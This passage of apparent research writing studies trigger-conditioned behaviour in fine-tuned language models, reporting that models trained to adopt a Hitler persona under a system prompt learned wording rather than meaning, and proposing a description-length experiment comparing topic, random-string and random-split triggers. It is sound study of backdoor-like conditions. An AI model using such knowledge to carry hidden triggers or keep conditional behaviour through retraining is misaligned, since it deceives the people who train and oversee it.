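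A model that seems to have learned a condition on meaning can turn out to have learned one on wording. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this training with an added system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models claimed to be Hitler almost every time with that prompt and never or hardly ever without it. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also produced the persona at substantial rates. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the models but produced the persona in 90% of answers from others, which differed only in the random seed of their training. The data did not determine the exact condition, and chance helped determine which one each model learned.

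A comparison of concepts with strings would also need a third case, because a network represents its input tokens very well, so a string can also be a known feature. In an illustrative calculation, a random string of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 50 bits to specify, and one feature from a list of a million takes about 20, so both descriptions are short. A string also has an advantage over a topic because it is always clearly present or absent, so the gate doesn't need intermediate values.

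A better contrast would be a random division of the training questions into two lists. No feature of the network would track the division, so the network would have to memorise which list each question is on. That takes one bit per question, or 6,000 bits for 6,000 questions. Voita and Titov used a similar contrast when they tested their probes on random parts of speech.

The missing experiment would train copies of one pretrained model to show the same new behaviour under one of three conditions: a familiar topic, a random string or a random division of the inputs. Researchers would keep the training method, the number of examples and the share of examples that meet the condition the same. They could then measure each copy's excess description length, as Donoway and colleagues do for other behaviours, and subtract that of a copy trained to show the behaviour all the time. The difference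 would estimate how much description length the condition adds. If existing features shorten the description of a condition, the topic and the string should both add far less than the random division. If the topic still added much more than the string, the likely reason would be errors on borderline cases of the topic.

The comparison would be relevant to C only if training continued on just the inputs for which the condition is false. That experiment would show whether the branch with the shorter description also survives longer. According to the analysis of weight decay, it would not necessarily do so, because weight decay shrinks long and short gates at the same rate.
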